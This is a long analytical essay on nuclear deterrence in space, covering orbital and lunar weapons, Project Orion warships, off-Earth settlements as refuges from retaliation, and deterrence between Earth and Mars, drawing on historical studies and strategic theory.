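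In November 2026 three German news organisations reported that Russia had built an armed version, Sputnik-S, and had stored it near Moscow for several years. Intelligence sources thought Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the claim propaganda, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). Pavel Podvig, who also doubted the reports about Perimeter, told Cole that the evidence was "extremely thin" and that keeping a bomb in orbit is not the best way to carry out such an attack. All nine nuclear states already have missiles that could carry a warhead into low orbit. A bomb already in orbit would mainly add surprise, because there would be no launch to detect.

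Stein thinks Russia has two reasons to want such a weapon: commercial satellites are helping Ukraine, and the United States is planning space-based interceptors. If those interceptors threatened Russia's ability to retaliate, a bomb that disabled them would help preserve mutual vulnerability. But the bomb would have to go off before the interceptors could engage Russia's missiles. Russian leaders who expected a nuclear war would therefore want to use it early, and American leaders would want to destroy it before Russia could use it.

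### Missiles on the Moon

Some American officers wanted to put nuclear weapons so far away that no surprise attack could reach them. In January 1958, three months after Sputnik, Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the US Air Force called the Moon "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage". The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit* gives his reasoning. Soviet missiles would take two to two and a half days to reach a lunar base, so an attack on it would give the United States that much warning. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States without first attacking the base, missiles from the Moon would destroy the Soviet Union about 48 hours later.

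The logic is sound, within limits, because an attacker cannot surprise two forces at once if one is half an hour away and the other is two days away.

The US Army and Air Force both studied lunar bases. In its Project Horizon study (1959), the Army argued for a manned military outpost, mainly to develop surveillance, communications and operations on the lunar surface. An Air Force plan from April 1960 called for a working base by June 1969. According to *Soldiers, Spies and the Moon* (Richelson 2014), the Air Force plan's options included a "Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System", though the planners thought they could put off deciding on it for three or four years.

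The Air Force's contractors found that the Moon was a poor place to watch the Earth from. A telescope that could make out features 300 metres wide from there could make out features about a tenth that size from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day. Three of the companies thought the Moon was more promising for retaliation, and Boeing proposed underground silos.

Submarines did the same job better than missiles on the Moon would have. The first one armed with Polaris missiles entered service in 1960, and by 1967 the Navy had spent $64 billion on 41 submarines and 5,000 missiles. Boeing expected its lunar programme to cost $30 billion by the end of 1967, but according to The Space Review, the Air Force could probably never have based more than a few missiles on the Moon. The leading deterrence theorists, including Brodie, Kahn and Wohlstetter, do not seem to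 have discussed basing missiles there.

### The Deep Space Force

A more ambitious plan used Project Orion, a design for a huge spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs exploding behind it. The Air Force needed a military reason to keep paying for the research. Captain Donald Mixson supplied one in a 1959 study, written with help from the physicists Ted Taylor and Freeman Dyson. It proposed three forces: one in low orbits, one in 24-hour orbits and one in deep space, at the Moon's distance or beyond.

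Historian George Dyson's *Project Orion*, published by Make, reprints Mixson's description of the deep-space force. About 20 ships, each with a crew of 20 to 30, would follow separate orbits for 15 to 20 years. Two crews would take turns, as on the Polaris submarines. An enemy attack would need a day or more to reach the ships, which would give them time to change course, release decoys or fire at the incoming weapons. Mixson assumed that the enemy would have to attack the ships and the United States together, so the launch against the ships would also warn the forces on Earth.

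The ships would need about 10 hours to carry out a strike, which Mixson counted as an advantage. Such a slow force would be nearly useless for a surprise attack, so he thought the United States could reasonably argue that it was for retaliation only. Unlike a missile, a ship could also turn back if the order had been a mistake. A missile crew on Earth had about 20 minutes to tell an attack from a false alarm. In Ellsberg's terms, the ships would have added a lot to the ability to retaliate and little to the ability to strike first.

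Mixson's timings depend on the United States being the only country with such ships. Crossing 250,000 miles, roughly the distance to the Moon, in 10 hours means averaging about 11 km per second, whereas Apollo's chemical rockets took about three days. If the Soviet Union had built its own Orions, they could also have reached the American ships in about 10 hours, and Mixson's study warned of "disastrous consequences" if an enemy built them first. An enemy could also have placed weapons near the ships in advance to avoid a long approach. Soviet designers later considered orbital mines of this kind, which would wait in space for six to eight months until a ground station detonated them.

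Nothing would have stopped the ships from moving into low orbit during a crisis, and the proposal already included a force there. Mixson suggested sending the fleet on manoeuvres to show that it could retaliate, but a rival that saw 20 ships turn towards the Earth would have had 10 hours to decide whether this was an exercise.

The Air Force wanted the ships for more than retaliation. A 1961 study by Captain Frederick Gorschboth, *Counterforce from Space*, is the best available source on the wider plan, because Mixson's work is still classified. The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think* describes a fleet that would carry interceptors and mines to stop Soviet missiles, as well as weapons to attack the ground. In January 1961, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had asked for an Orion-based station that could attack other spacecraft, and even moons or planets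 that an enemy occupied. A state that could destroy its rival's spacecraft and then block its missiles would have much of what a first strike requires.

The order of events would have made intentions even harder to read. Destroying an enemy spacecraft is defensive if the craft is about to attack but offensive if it is waiting to retaliate. In May 1959, the commander of Strategic Air Command warned in a secret message that "only delicate timing" would separate the two.

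*Tough Tommy's Space Force* (Ziarnick 2019) calls Power the true father of the Air Force's space effort. In 1962 the Air Force's leaders wanted to spend $1.36 billion on Orion and the station over five years, 18 percent of its planned space development budget. The civilian Secretary of the Air Force did not ask the Pentagon for the money, because he knew McNamara would refuse. This was probably the right decision. The Navy was already hiding missiles under the sea, and twenty ships would have been a small number of very valuable targets. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each ship would have had a 12 percent chance of destroying them all.

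### Weapons that arrive from orbit

An orbital weapon can take away the warning that distance gives. In 1968 the Soviet Union declared its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System ready for use. A missile would put a warhead into a low orbit, and before the warhead had circled the Earth once, a small rocket would slow it so that it fell on its target. The warhead could approach the United States over Antarctica, while American radars faced north.

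Even on the northern route, a warhead in orbit would have given less warning than an ordinary long-range missile, because it would have flown lower and radar cannot detect anything below the horizon. An ordinary missile climbs to about 1,200 km, where a radar can detect it from some 4,100 km away. The same radar could detect a warhead in a 150 km orbit from only about 1,400 km away, or three minutes before it arrived.

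According to Stein, the Soviet Union built the system to get past American missile defences, which would make it a second-strike weapon. It was too inaccurate to destroy silos, and the US government chose to overlook it. But even an inaccurate warhead can destroy a bomber base or a capital city, the targets for which a few minutes of warning matter most. The Soviet Union dismantled the system in 1983. China has since tested an orbital system, and Russia's Sarmat missile restores the option of attacking from the south.

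Warning satellites reduce the problem because they detect the launch, whichever direction the missile flies, but they cannot show at that moment where an orbital warhead will come down. A country facing such weapons also depends more on its warning satellites and would have more reason to panic if it lost them.

The flight times for the Moon and deep space in this comparison come from Boushey and Mixson. The others are rough calculations or typical values.

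| Where the weapon waits | Time to hit a target on Earth | Time for an attack to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silo | About 30 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Silo, by the southern orbital route | Just over an hour | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Submarine | 10 to 30 minutes | The attacker has to find it first |
| Low orbit | 10 to 45 minutes, after a wait of up to 12 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Deep space, with Orion ships | About 10 hours | A day or more |
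| The Moon | About 2 days | 2 to 2.5 days |

Low orbit is the worst of these places for crisis stability because each side would do better by attacking first. A single weapon there passes near a given target only about twice a day, so its owner would need many weapons or have to time the attack to suit the orbit. The rival would get no warning from a launch, but it could destroy the weapon within minutes because it would already know the weapon's path.

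### Can a weapon hide in space?

Submarines can hide because sea water blocks radar and light. Space blocks neither, and a warm ship stands out against its very cold background. Every square metre of a surface at room temperature gives off about 400 watts of heat, and a ship with 20 people on board cannot stop giving off heat. Orion's engine would have been even easier to spot, because each pulse was a nuclear explosion. Anyone who has tracked a ship can predict its path while its engine is off, whereas a submarine can change course unseen.

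However, a ship is harder to find when it is further away. At ten times the distance, its heat looks a hundred times fainter and a rival must search a thousand times the volume. In 2008, astronomers found a four-metre asteroid only about 19 hours before it hit the atmosphere over Sudan. A small, unmanned missile that radiated its heat away from the Earth might stay hidden for a long time, unless the rival also had telescopes beyond it. Any country with a satellite in lunar orbit can now see the far side of the Moon, which an American general recommended as a hiding place in 1958 because it can't be seen from Earth.

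Tracking is also worse in practice than physics allows. The standard public catalogue gives each satellite's position on the assumption that it will not manoeuvre, but many of the more than 15,000 active satellites do. Swope told the CSIS audience that the assumption is no longer good enough. Large changes of orbit use a lot of fuel, however, so a satellite can usually escape attention only for a while. Goodman expects better tracking to favour attackers, because it removes the defender's hiding places and the uncertainty that makes leaders hesitate.

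A satellite's purpose is much easier to hide than its location. Schneider and Süß point out that nobody can identify a nuclear payload from the outside. Cosmos 2553 has been in a known orbit since 2022, and governments still disagree about what it is for. This kind of secrecy doesn't suit stable deterrence, because a retaliatory force needs to hide its location while its owner wants everyone to know what it can do. It is more useful for a surprise attack, which works best with a weapon that looks harmless, even if everyone knows where it is.

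## Would settlements off Earth offer an escape from retaliation?

Mutually assured destruction deters a first strike by leaving each side's population exposed to retaliation. So far, everyone has lived on Earth, within about half an hour of the other side's missiles. If part of what a leader cares about were on Mars, that leader would lose less to retaliation and be less deterred from striking first.

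Let e be the share of what the leader values that retaliation cannot reach. The damage then falls from D to (1 − e)D, and the smallest prize that would justify a first strike becomes

V* = (I + (1 − p)(1 − e)D) / p.

The table uses the same figures as before: a 10 percent chance of disarming the rival, with D at 100 and I at 1.

| What the leader values | e | Smallest prize that justifies attacking |
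| --- | --- | --- |
| Every living person equally, with a million settlers on Mars | 0.0001 | 910 |
| The people on Earth and the survival of humanity, in equal measure | 0.5 | 460 |
| Mostly the survival of a movement that has a secure branch on Mars | 0.9 | 100 |
| Only that movement's survival | 1 | 10 |

A million settlers would be about 0.01 percent of humanity, too few to matter to a leader who counts people. For that leader, e would not reach 0.1 until more than 900 million people lived off Earth. But a million could be plenty for a leader who mainly wants a lineage, a movement or the species to continue. If e is 0.9, the threshold falls from 910 to 100, the same drop as if the victim had only a one-in-ten chance of choosing to fire its surviving weapons.

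Settlements would mainly encourage attacks by leaders who want to gain something, and would do less to encourage attacks made out of fear. If 90 percent of what a leader values is out of reach, a rival's first strike would destroy 90 percent less of it, so waiting is less frightening. When a strike has an even chance of disarming the rival, the leader would have to think a rival attack 60 percent likely to justify striking first, up from 51 percent, because the penalty for attacking stays the same and so matters more.

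The political scientist Daniel Deudney comes close to this argument in *Dark Skies* (2020), which opposes large-scale space settlement. Joseph Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, quotes Deudney's warning about "significant moral hazards" in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), meaning that people who feel insured take more risks. Deudney also expects expansion to loosen the restraints on dangerous technologies. Gottlieb doubts this for artificial superintelligence, because settlers would know that distance could not protect them from it. His argument is much weaker for a nuclear war on Earth, since distance would protect settlers from that.

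### What the leader would have to want

A leader who cares more about a movement than about people will find a strike more tempting only if they still want what victory would bring. Someone who has stopped caring about Earth has little to gain by winning a war there. If the value of winning (V) shrinks by the same proportion as the harm from retaliation (D), a strike is no more tempting than before. The dangerous case is a leader who could bear to lose Earth but badly wants to defeat the rival, perhaps because the rival might one day destroy the settlement.

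Leaders also value their own lives, and the ones who command nuclear weapons live on Earth. Moving to Mars before a war would take months, and the rival would probably notice. Once they were there, each message from Earth would take 3 to 22 minutes to reach them.

Most people do not seem to have the values that would make e large. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) describes a survey of Americans and Britons about three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Of those who did, only about 23.5 percent thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. For the rest, the survival of some 80 million people was worth no more than half of what was at stake. They would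 presumably value the survival of a settlement of one million even less.

But the average person's values may be a poor guide to those of the first government with a secure settlement. Gottlieb argues that democracies will struggle to pay for a project that mostly benefits people a century away. In one survey, participants would give up 45 lives in 100 years' time to save one today, although another survey that worded the question differently found a ratio of about three to one. A totalitarian party obsessed with preserving its rule might find the money more easily. Gottlieb worries that such a party would make its settlers miserable, but it would also be the kind of government for which e was large.

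A leader who cares only about the survival of the species would already have little to fear from retaliation, because even a very large nuclear war might leave survivors on Earth. A settlement would reduce that fear only to the extent that the war threatened to kill everyone on Earth.

### The same objection to shelters

Strategists had a version of this argument during the Cold War about civil defence, which proposed that people escape to basements or collective farms. Schelling thought that protecting one's own population could look like preparing to attack. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reprinted by Atomic Archive, gives both sides. Supporters said that civil defence strengthened deterrence by making American retaliation more credible. Critics feared that nuclear war would become more likely if people came to think of it as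 "survivable" rather than "unthinkable".

Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* reports that from 1974 Defense Secretary Schlesinger and other officials wanted a major expansion of civil defence, partly to make threats of limited nuclear war more believable. Herman Kahn valued civil defence for more than the lives it might save. He told Time, in *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields*, that it could be crucial to the survival of "Western ideals and institutions". A leader might think the same about a settlement off Earth.

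The Soviet Union took civil defence more seriously than the United States did. RAND researcher Edward Geist studied Soviet archives for the years up to 1962 and reports in *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense in the Journal of Cold War* (2012) that the government built shelters in significant numbers and at considerable expense, but that they could not have protected the population from an all-out American attack. Khrushchev therefore had no escape for his people when he took his greatest risk, putting missiles in Cuba.

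By the 1970s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting closer to having an escape from retaliation. The National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977) summarises an intelligence estimate of what 2,200 American weapons aimed at economic targets would do.

| Time to prepare | Soviet deaths |
| --- | --- |
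| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million |

A week of evacuation would have cut deaths by almost 90 percent. For a leader who counted only lives, e would be nearly 0.9, thousands of times its value for a million settlers on Mars. Yet the study concluded that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be confident that it would work and because it would not save their economy.

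The estimate also assumed that the United States would not target the evacuees. According to Atomic Archive, the US arms control agency replied in 1978 that evacuation might limit deaths to 25–35 million, but that about 50 million might die if the United States targeted the evacuees. If it also used its reserve weapons and exploded them at ground level, which produces much more fallout, the toll would be 70–85 million. A rival could also target a settlement. A weapon might take months to reach Mars, but retaliation doesn't have to be quick, and people who need sealed habitats to breathe are easier to kill than people scattered across farmland. So e is large only if the rival cannot attack the settlement or chooses not to.

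There is no good evidence that shelters ever made a government more willing to risk war, though the evidence is thin. The 1977 study was an American judgement about what Soviet leaders thought. A later CIA estimate, *Soviet Civil Defense*, found that Soviet leaders did see their programme as an advantage, but that their decisions in a crisis would depend on many other military and political factors. The Office of Technology Assessment did not try to assess how civil defence would affect crisis stability, as Atomic Archive shows. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) gave a reason to doubt that it mattered much. He did not expect a Soviet first strike while the United States could still kill millions of Russians. If he was right, reducing the damage from retaliation would do little to make a first strike more likely until very little damage remained.

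The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that the real danger was an imbalance in civil defence, because the Soviet Union might think that it alone could survive a war. On that view, similar programmes on both sides would be stabilising. The argument makes sense if leaders mainly want to end a war better off than their rival, as Kahn believed. If they care about their own losses, similar programmes are destabilising, because protecting both populations makes both sides more willing to risk war. The same disagreement would arise if the United States and China each had a settlement on Mars.

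One advantage of settlements over evacuation is that they would probably alarm rivals less. Atomic Archive lists fear of increasing the risk of an American attack among the Soviet Union's possible reasons for not evacuating its cities. An evacuation takes days, so it could happen in the middle of a crisis and look like the last step before a strike. Nobody could move a population to Mars that quickly. Mariner 7, an unmanned probe, took 128 days just to fly past the planet in 1969. A settlement would change the balance over decades, giving rivals time to adjust.

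### When could a settlement survive alone?

A settlement that needs supplies from Earth offers no escape from retaliation, because a war that destroyed Earth's factories and launch sites would eventually kill the settlers too. A government that has spent decades building such a settlement therefore has one more reason to avoid war.

Estimates of how many settlers it would take vary enormously, depending on how much loss the settlement must be able to survive. Gottlieb cites a calculation that 110 people might be enough to survive on another planet, but its author admitted that infertility, inbreeding or an accident to critical machinery could wipe out such a small group. Gottlieb suggests one million, so that the settlement could lose many people and machines and still recover.

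The planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt estimate that a Mars settlement would need at least about 100 years to produce enough food for that many people. This assumes the settlers live on plants, insects and food grown from cells, and dig some 9,000 miles of farming tunnels lit mostly by LEDs. Gottlieb adds that halving the population might not halve the wait, since building the first farms and factories could take longer than expanding them.

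Computer chips, medicines and parts for the air system would probably be harder for a settlement to make than food. A settlement could make 99 percent of its supplies by weight and still fail for lack of these. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on an online forum, points out that people on another planet would need technology at least as good as today's just to stay alive, and might rely on Earth to manufacture it.

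Another commenter replies that the settlers might only have to outlast the catastrophe and then return. That would be easier, but whether they could do it depends on how long they must wait and whether their ships can make the journey without help. If they had spare parts for five years and Earth stayed uninhabitable for ten, the parts would run out halfway through the wait.

By the time a settlement could survive alone, it might no longer preserve what its founders valued. Gottlieb expects the first settlements to be extensions of countries on Earth, and some may later become independent. A leader in Washington or Beijing who wanted to preserve a nation or a party would gain little from a Martian society that had rejected it. For such a leader, e might peak early and then decline, even as the settlement became more secure.

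### More wars, but less chance of extinction

Al Globus, a longtime advocate of space settlement, argues against Deudney in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that settlements could save humanity from a war that would otherwise end it. He says they would turn most threats to humanity's existence into survivable catastrophes, and the settlers could later repopulate Earth. Globus thinks no one can say whether settlement would make war more or less likely, but he expects it to make a war that ended humanity much less likely.

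Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) states the argument more exactly. A catastrophe can cause extinction only if it reaches every "pocket" of humanity, and settlements make extinction less likely by creating pockets that need not share Earth's fate. One objection is that people would take war with them. Gottlieb accepts that a nuclear war could happen on Mars, but replies that a war on Earth need not spread there. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, treats war as a partly shared risk, meaning that if it affects one planet, it is somewhat more likely to affect the others.

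The chance that nuclear war causes extinction is the chance of a war, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone on Earth, multiplied by the chance that any settlements off Earth then fail too. Settling space could raise the chance of war and lower the chance that no settlement survives it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this over a century, and assume that an average war kills a billion people.

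| | No settlement | Self-sufficient settlement | Settlement that leaders wrongly think is self-sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of nuclear war | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that the war kills everyone on Earth | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the settlement then fails | No settlement | 30% | 100% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | 0.045% | 0.15% |
| Expected deaths from war | 100 million | 150 million | 150 million |

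In the second column, settlement cuts the chance of extinction by more than half but adds 50 million expected deaths. Extinction would become more likely only if war became more than three times as likely. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends mostly on how much weight future generations deserve. Gottlieb thinks that in expectation nearly everything of value lies in the future, which would favour settlement. Even so, the answer in the 2023 paper is a hesitant yes, because it rests on several moral and factual assumptions that might be wrong. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today would probably reject settlement. The outcome in the last column is worse on both counts, and it could easily happen, because the only way to test whether a settlement would survive the loss of Earth is to cut it off for years.

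Refuges on Earth might provide much of the same protection for less money. Seth Baum and colleagues, whom Gottlieb quotes, concluded that refuges in space are unlikely to be the better choice if the only goal is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. In *Should we colonize space to mitigate x-risk?* (2019), Nick D. and Rob S. agree that "lifeboats" on Earth are more practical and protect against most of the same dangers, though not against something like a large asteroid. They worry that lifeboats are too easy to shut down once people lose interest. But moving the refuge to Earth would not remove the hostage problem. A leader who cared only that humanity survived could be tempted by a well-stocked bunker as much as by a city on Mars, and the bunker could be ready many decades sooner. Such a refuge would not be new for leaders who care most about themselves, since the 1977 study found that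 the Soviet Union already had shelter space for about 110,000 officials.

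## Could Earth, Mars and other settlements deter one another?

A settlement on Mars might begin as one country's refuge and later become a power with weapons of its own. Daniel Deudney thinks deterrence between such a settlement and Earth would eventually fail, which is one of his main reasons for wanting humanity to delay settling space for at least several centuries. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks the fragility of life in space could keep the peace, much as nuclear weapons may have done on Earth. Both may be partly right, because a young settlement and a self-sufficient one would face very different problems.

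### Deudney's argument

*Dark Skies* starts with the history of long-range missiles, which fly through space and which Deudney, quoted in Boston Review, calls "the quintessential space weapon". If they count as space weapons, the main effect of going into space so far has been to make nuclear war more likely. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, suspects that Deudney makes this claim to establish danger as the default expectation. Bowen, who studies space warfare, objects that nobody calls an arrow an air weapon because it flies through the air, and that Deudney underrates the satellites that warn of attacks and check compliance with treaties. The label does prove very little, but missiles created a real danger by cutting the warning of an attack from hours to half an hour.

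According to one argument about the future, settlements far from each other would develop different cultures and eventually, through evolution or genetic engineering, different bodies. They would have no common government, so each would arm itself against the others. Earth would be at a disadvantage because it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well and is an easy target from above. Settlers who learned to move asteroids for peaceful reasons could also use them as weapons. Under this pressure, governments on Earth would abandon their arms treaties and might submit to a single authoritarian state. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes the conclusion that expansion into the solar system "is likely to lead to highly violent war".

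Earth's deeper gravity well puts it at less of a disadvantage than Deudney suggests. A rocket needs to reach about 11.2 km per second to escape from Earth but only about 5 from Mars, so leaving Earth takes about five times as much energy per kilogram. Falling objects also hit Earth harder. But a kilogram that falls to Earth from far away arrives with the energy of only about 15 kg of TNT, while a modern nuclear warhead releases the energy of roughly a million kilograms of TNT for every kilogram it weighs. Gravity would therefore give Mars a big advantage in a war fought with rocks but only a minor one in a nuclear war. Earth also has a thick atmosphere that destroys small rocks, while Mars has almost none.

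Al Globus argues in The Space Review that Deudney never quantifies anything and never compares the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth. The second criticism is more serious, because Deudney recommends one of those futures over the other. But Globus doesn't estimate the chance of war between worlds either.

Britain's history with its settler colonies is a rough guide to how often Earth and its settlements might fight. Bayesian Investor's review of *Dark Skies* (2023) counts about 11 years of war between them over four centuries and finds this reassuring, but the same record would be much less reassuring with nuclear weapons. Those 11 years were two wars with the Americans, and at a rate of two wars every 400 years, the chance of at least one in a given century is 39 percent. However, Canada, Australia and New Zealand became independent without a war against Britain, and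 they have stayed at peace with it without a common government or threats of mutual destruction.

Deudney gives no date for a war between Earth and Mars. The New Atlantis notes that English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and that a rebellion on Mars could take two or three times as long because settling there is so much harder. That would put the war 300 to 450 years after the first settlement. We probably can't predict its weapons any better than someone in 1600 could have predicted today's.

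Another objection is that the worlds might not need to deter each other. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, argues that settlements could join a federal government from the start, as new American states did. Crawford doesn't think the solar system is too large for this, because a message reaches Mars in about 20 minutes, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. But soldiers and officials in 1787 travelled about as fast as the news, while a federal government on Earth would hear of a Martian rebellion within minutes and need months to send anyone.

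If Earth unified, as Deudney predicts, the effect on deterrence would be mixed. An armed Mars would have to deter one government instead of nine nuclear states. An outside threat would not necessarily make this government a tyranny. Globus notes that North and South Korea faced similar threats and ended up with opposite kinds of government. Roy (2020), in a review of *Dark Skies*, suggests that settlements might restrain a world dictatorship, since there would be no other outside power to do so.

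### Would fear lead one planet to strike first?

The writer Forrest Landry reaches a more extreme conclusion than Deudney. Landry argues that slow communication between Earth and Mars would make their cultures diverge, and then their technologies, until neither planet could keep track of the other's weapons. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, and one of them would inevitably strike first.

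A delay of 22 minutes seems too short to have these effects. It would add only 22 minutes to the time one planet took to learn of the other's discoveries, whether they were published or uncovered by spies. Governments can also hide weapons from rivals on the same planet. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

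Still, Landry is right that monitoring would be difficult. Satellites can count silos on Earth, but settlers on Mars would probably live and work mostly underground. They might also have good reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who searched a sealed habitat thoroughly enough to find a hidden weapons factory would also learn how to cut off its air. Coe and Vaynman found a less severe version of this trade-off in arms control on Earth.

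Even great fear of a hidden arsenal does not make a first strike sensible. In the first-strike model, a state with nothing to gain from war and only a 10 percent chance of disarming its rival should wait unless it is about 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. This threshold stays the same even if either side's attack would destroy a whole planet, because the extra damage makes striking and waiting worse in the same proportion.

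Landry's argument works only if a surprise attack could prevent retaliation. Hiding weapons makes that harder, because an attacker can't target weapons it doesn't know about. But one side might secretly discover a way to disarm the other, or might attack early because it feared its rival was about to attack.

### How distance protects the ability to retaliate

The distances and delays for Mars in this table follow from the range Globus gives. The last row shows how fast a weapon would have to travel to hit its target half an hour after the target sees the launch.

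| | Washington and Moscow | Earth and Mars at their closest | Earth and Mars at their farthest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | About 7,800 km | 54.6 million km | 401 million km |
| Time for a signal to arrive | Less than 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time for a question and answer | Less than 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Speed that leaves half an hour's warning | About 7 km per second, as with existing missiles | 9 percent of the speed of light | 43 percent of the speed of light |

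No existing engine comes close to the speeds in the last two columns. The fastest spacecraft so far, which the Sun's gravity helped accelerate, reached less than 0.1 percent of the speed of light. At 9 percent, each kilogram of the weapon would carry as much energy as 90,000 tons of TNT, and the attacker would first have to supply that energy.

An attack from Mars on Earth using ordinary rockets would take months to arrive. If Earth saw the launch, it could fire all its missiles aimed at Mars, even from fixed silos, long before the first Martian warhead arrived. Its leaders could also spend weeks checking whether the attack was real. Launching vulnerable missiles on warning would therefore be much safer between planets than it is on Earth.

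A long flight would also make some defences more effective. Balloon decoys work on a half-hour flight, but over months sunlight would push them away from the real warheads. By a rough calculation, at Earth's distance from the Sun, a one-kilogram balloon with a cross-section of one square metre would drift about 15,000 km in a month, while a 300 kg warhead of the same size would drift about 50 km. To stay with the warheads, decoys would have to be nearly as heavy. If defences became good enough to stop almost everything, each planet could protect itself, and mutually assured destruction would no longer describe the situation.

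All of this depends on seeing the launch and recognising it as an attack. A small, cold weapon might go unnoticed for most of its journey. Astronomers had only 19 hours' notice of the 2008 Sudan asteroid, but even that was 38 times as long as a missile's flight between continents. One side could also place weapons near the other's planet years before a war.

Trade would also bring large freighters, and Roy worries about the power of anyone who controls one. A 1,000-tonne ship that failed to slow down and reached Earth at 12 km per second would carry the energy of about 17 kilotons of TNT, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb. The atmosphere would probably break up much of the ship, but a habitat on Mars would have less protection. Hundreds of freighters might be on their way at any time, and nobody could treat each one as an attack.

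Earth and Mars line up for a fuel-efficient flight only about once every 26 months, a cycle with no equivalent between states on Earth. Globus criticises Deudney for applying a theory about states on a sphere to worlds that are always moving relative to each other. The distance between Earth and Mars varies more than sevenfold, whereas France and Germany always share a border. The cycle might help deterrence by leaving long periods in which an attack would be very expensive. It might also concentrate the danger in the launch windows, when a government that feared its rival would have to decide whether to attack before the window closed.

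The delay in communications would probably be tolerable. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, so an answer from Mars in 45 minutes would be fast. But the Sun disrupts radio signals between the planets for about two weeks every 26 months, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft during that time. Two armed planets would want relay satellites positioned well to the side of the Sun, and both would have to avoid interfering with them.

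### A settlement that cannot hit back

Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* describes Cockell's argument that mutually assured destruction could bring peace between planets. A large hole in a dome could kill thousands of people, so settlers would have a strong reason to avoid war. Earth is vulnerable too, because its gravity speeds up anything an enemy throws at it.

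Britt makes a similar case in *Mutually Assured Destruction Will End Space War* after interviewing Cockell, although Cockell's own remarks are mostly about politics inside a settlement. Cockell says that violent revolution makes little sense where the environment is "instantaneously lethal", and that workers who refused to run the oxygen machines would have enormous power without hurting anyone. This is a good reason to expect restraint among people who share an air supply, but Earth and Mars would not share one.

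Mutual deterrence requires both a vulnerable population and weapons that remain usable after a first strike. Fragile habitats make a settlement's population vulnerable, but they also make it harder to keep its weapons usable. Suppose a million settlers live in 100 sealed habitats and control their missiles from inside them. An attack with 100 warheads could kill all the settlers, including everyone who might retaliate. If the settlers struck first with ten warheads, they might kill tens of millions of people in Earth's largest cities, but around 99 percent of humanity would survive. Nautilus concludes that a Martian settlement would be too fragile to start a war until people had made the planet much more like Earth.

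For a long time, then, only Earth could deter the other side by threatening assured destruction. It might not even need weapons if it could stop sending the settlement supplies. This imbalance need not lead to war. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some prominent people argued that it should attack before losing its advantage.

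That argument could apply again as the settlement grew. Earth would have its last chance to disarm Mars shortly before Mars had a secure force, so the most dangerous period might be while the settlement was becoming independent. The settlement could reduce the danger by not building weapons until it could protect them, but it might not trust Earth enough to wait.

A mature settlement would not need to match Earth's arsenal. A few dozen warheads that were sure to arrive could deter most governments, as Britain and France assume today. The settlers would have to keep these weapons well away from their habitats, perhaps in orbit around the Sun, and have a way to fire them even if everyone on Mars was dead. That would require either crews who spend years in space or an automatic system like Perimeter, with the same risk of a mistaken launch.

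Dependence on Earth could restrain a settlement even before it had such a force. Roy expects settlements to need fresh supplies of plants, animals and microbes from Earth, possibly for a very long time, so destroying Earth would also harm the attacker. This protects Earth as a whole much better than it protects any one country, because a settlement at war with the United States could still trade with China. Rivalries could become very complicated if there were many independent settlements, since 100 settlements would form 4,950 pairs.

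Deudney also fears that biological weapons would become more usable. On Earth, a disease deadly enough to destroy an enemy would probably spread back to the attacker, and this risk discourages its use. Bayesian Investor quotes Deudney's warning that this restraint disappears once the enemies belong to different species, but replies that the outcome depends more on how quickly defences develop. The restraint could weaken much sooner than Deudney suggests, because months of travel through space would act as a quarantine even if everyone was still human.

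### Asteroids as weapons

In 1964, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox suggested capturing an asteroid between 2 and 8 km wide and using it as a "planetoid bomb", a scheme Deudney describes in Open Forum's *Planet wars*. Cole and Cox called it "the ideal deterrent system" because bringing it down on a target would take at least several hours, so an enemy would not fear a surprise attack. They also thought the owner might escape retaliation because the impact would look like a natural disaster. These two advantages conflict, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows who will use it and why. A weapon that nobody can trace is useful mainly for an unprovoked attack.

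An asteroid impact can release enormous energy, though some accounts exaggerate it. A stony asteroid 300 metres wide, hitting at 20 km per second, would release about 1,800 megatons, the same as 9,000 warheads of 200 kilotons each. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons, roughly 40,000 times the energy of 12,000 such warheads. Yet the catalogue description of *Dark Skies* says that planetoid bombs could be millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons.

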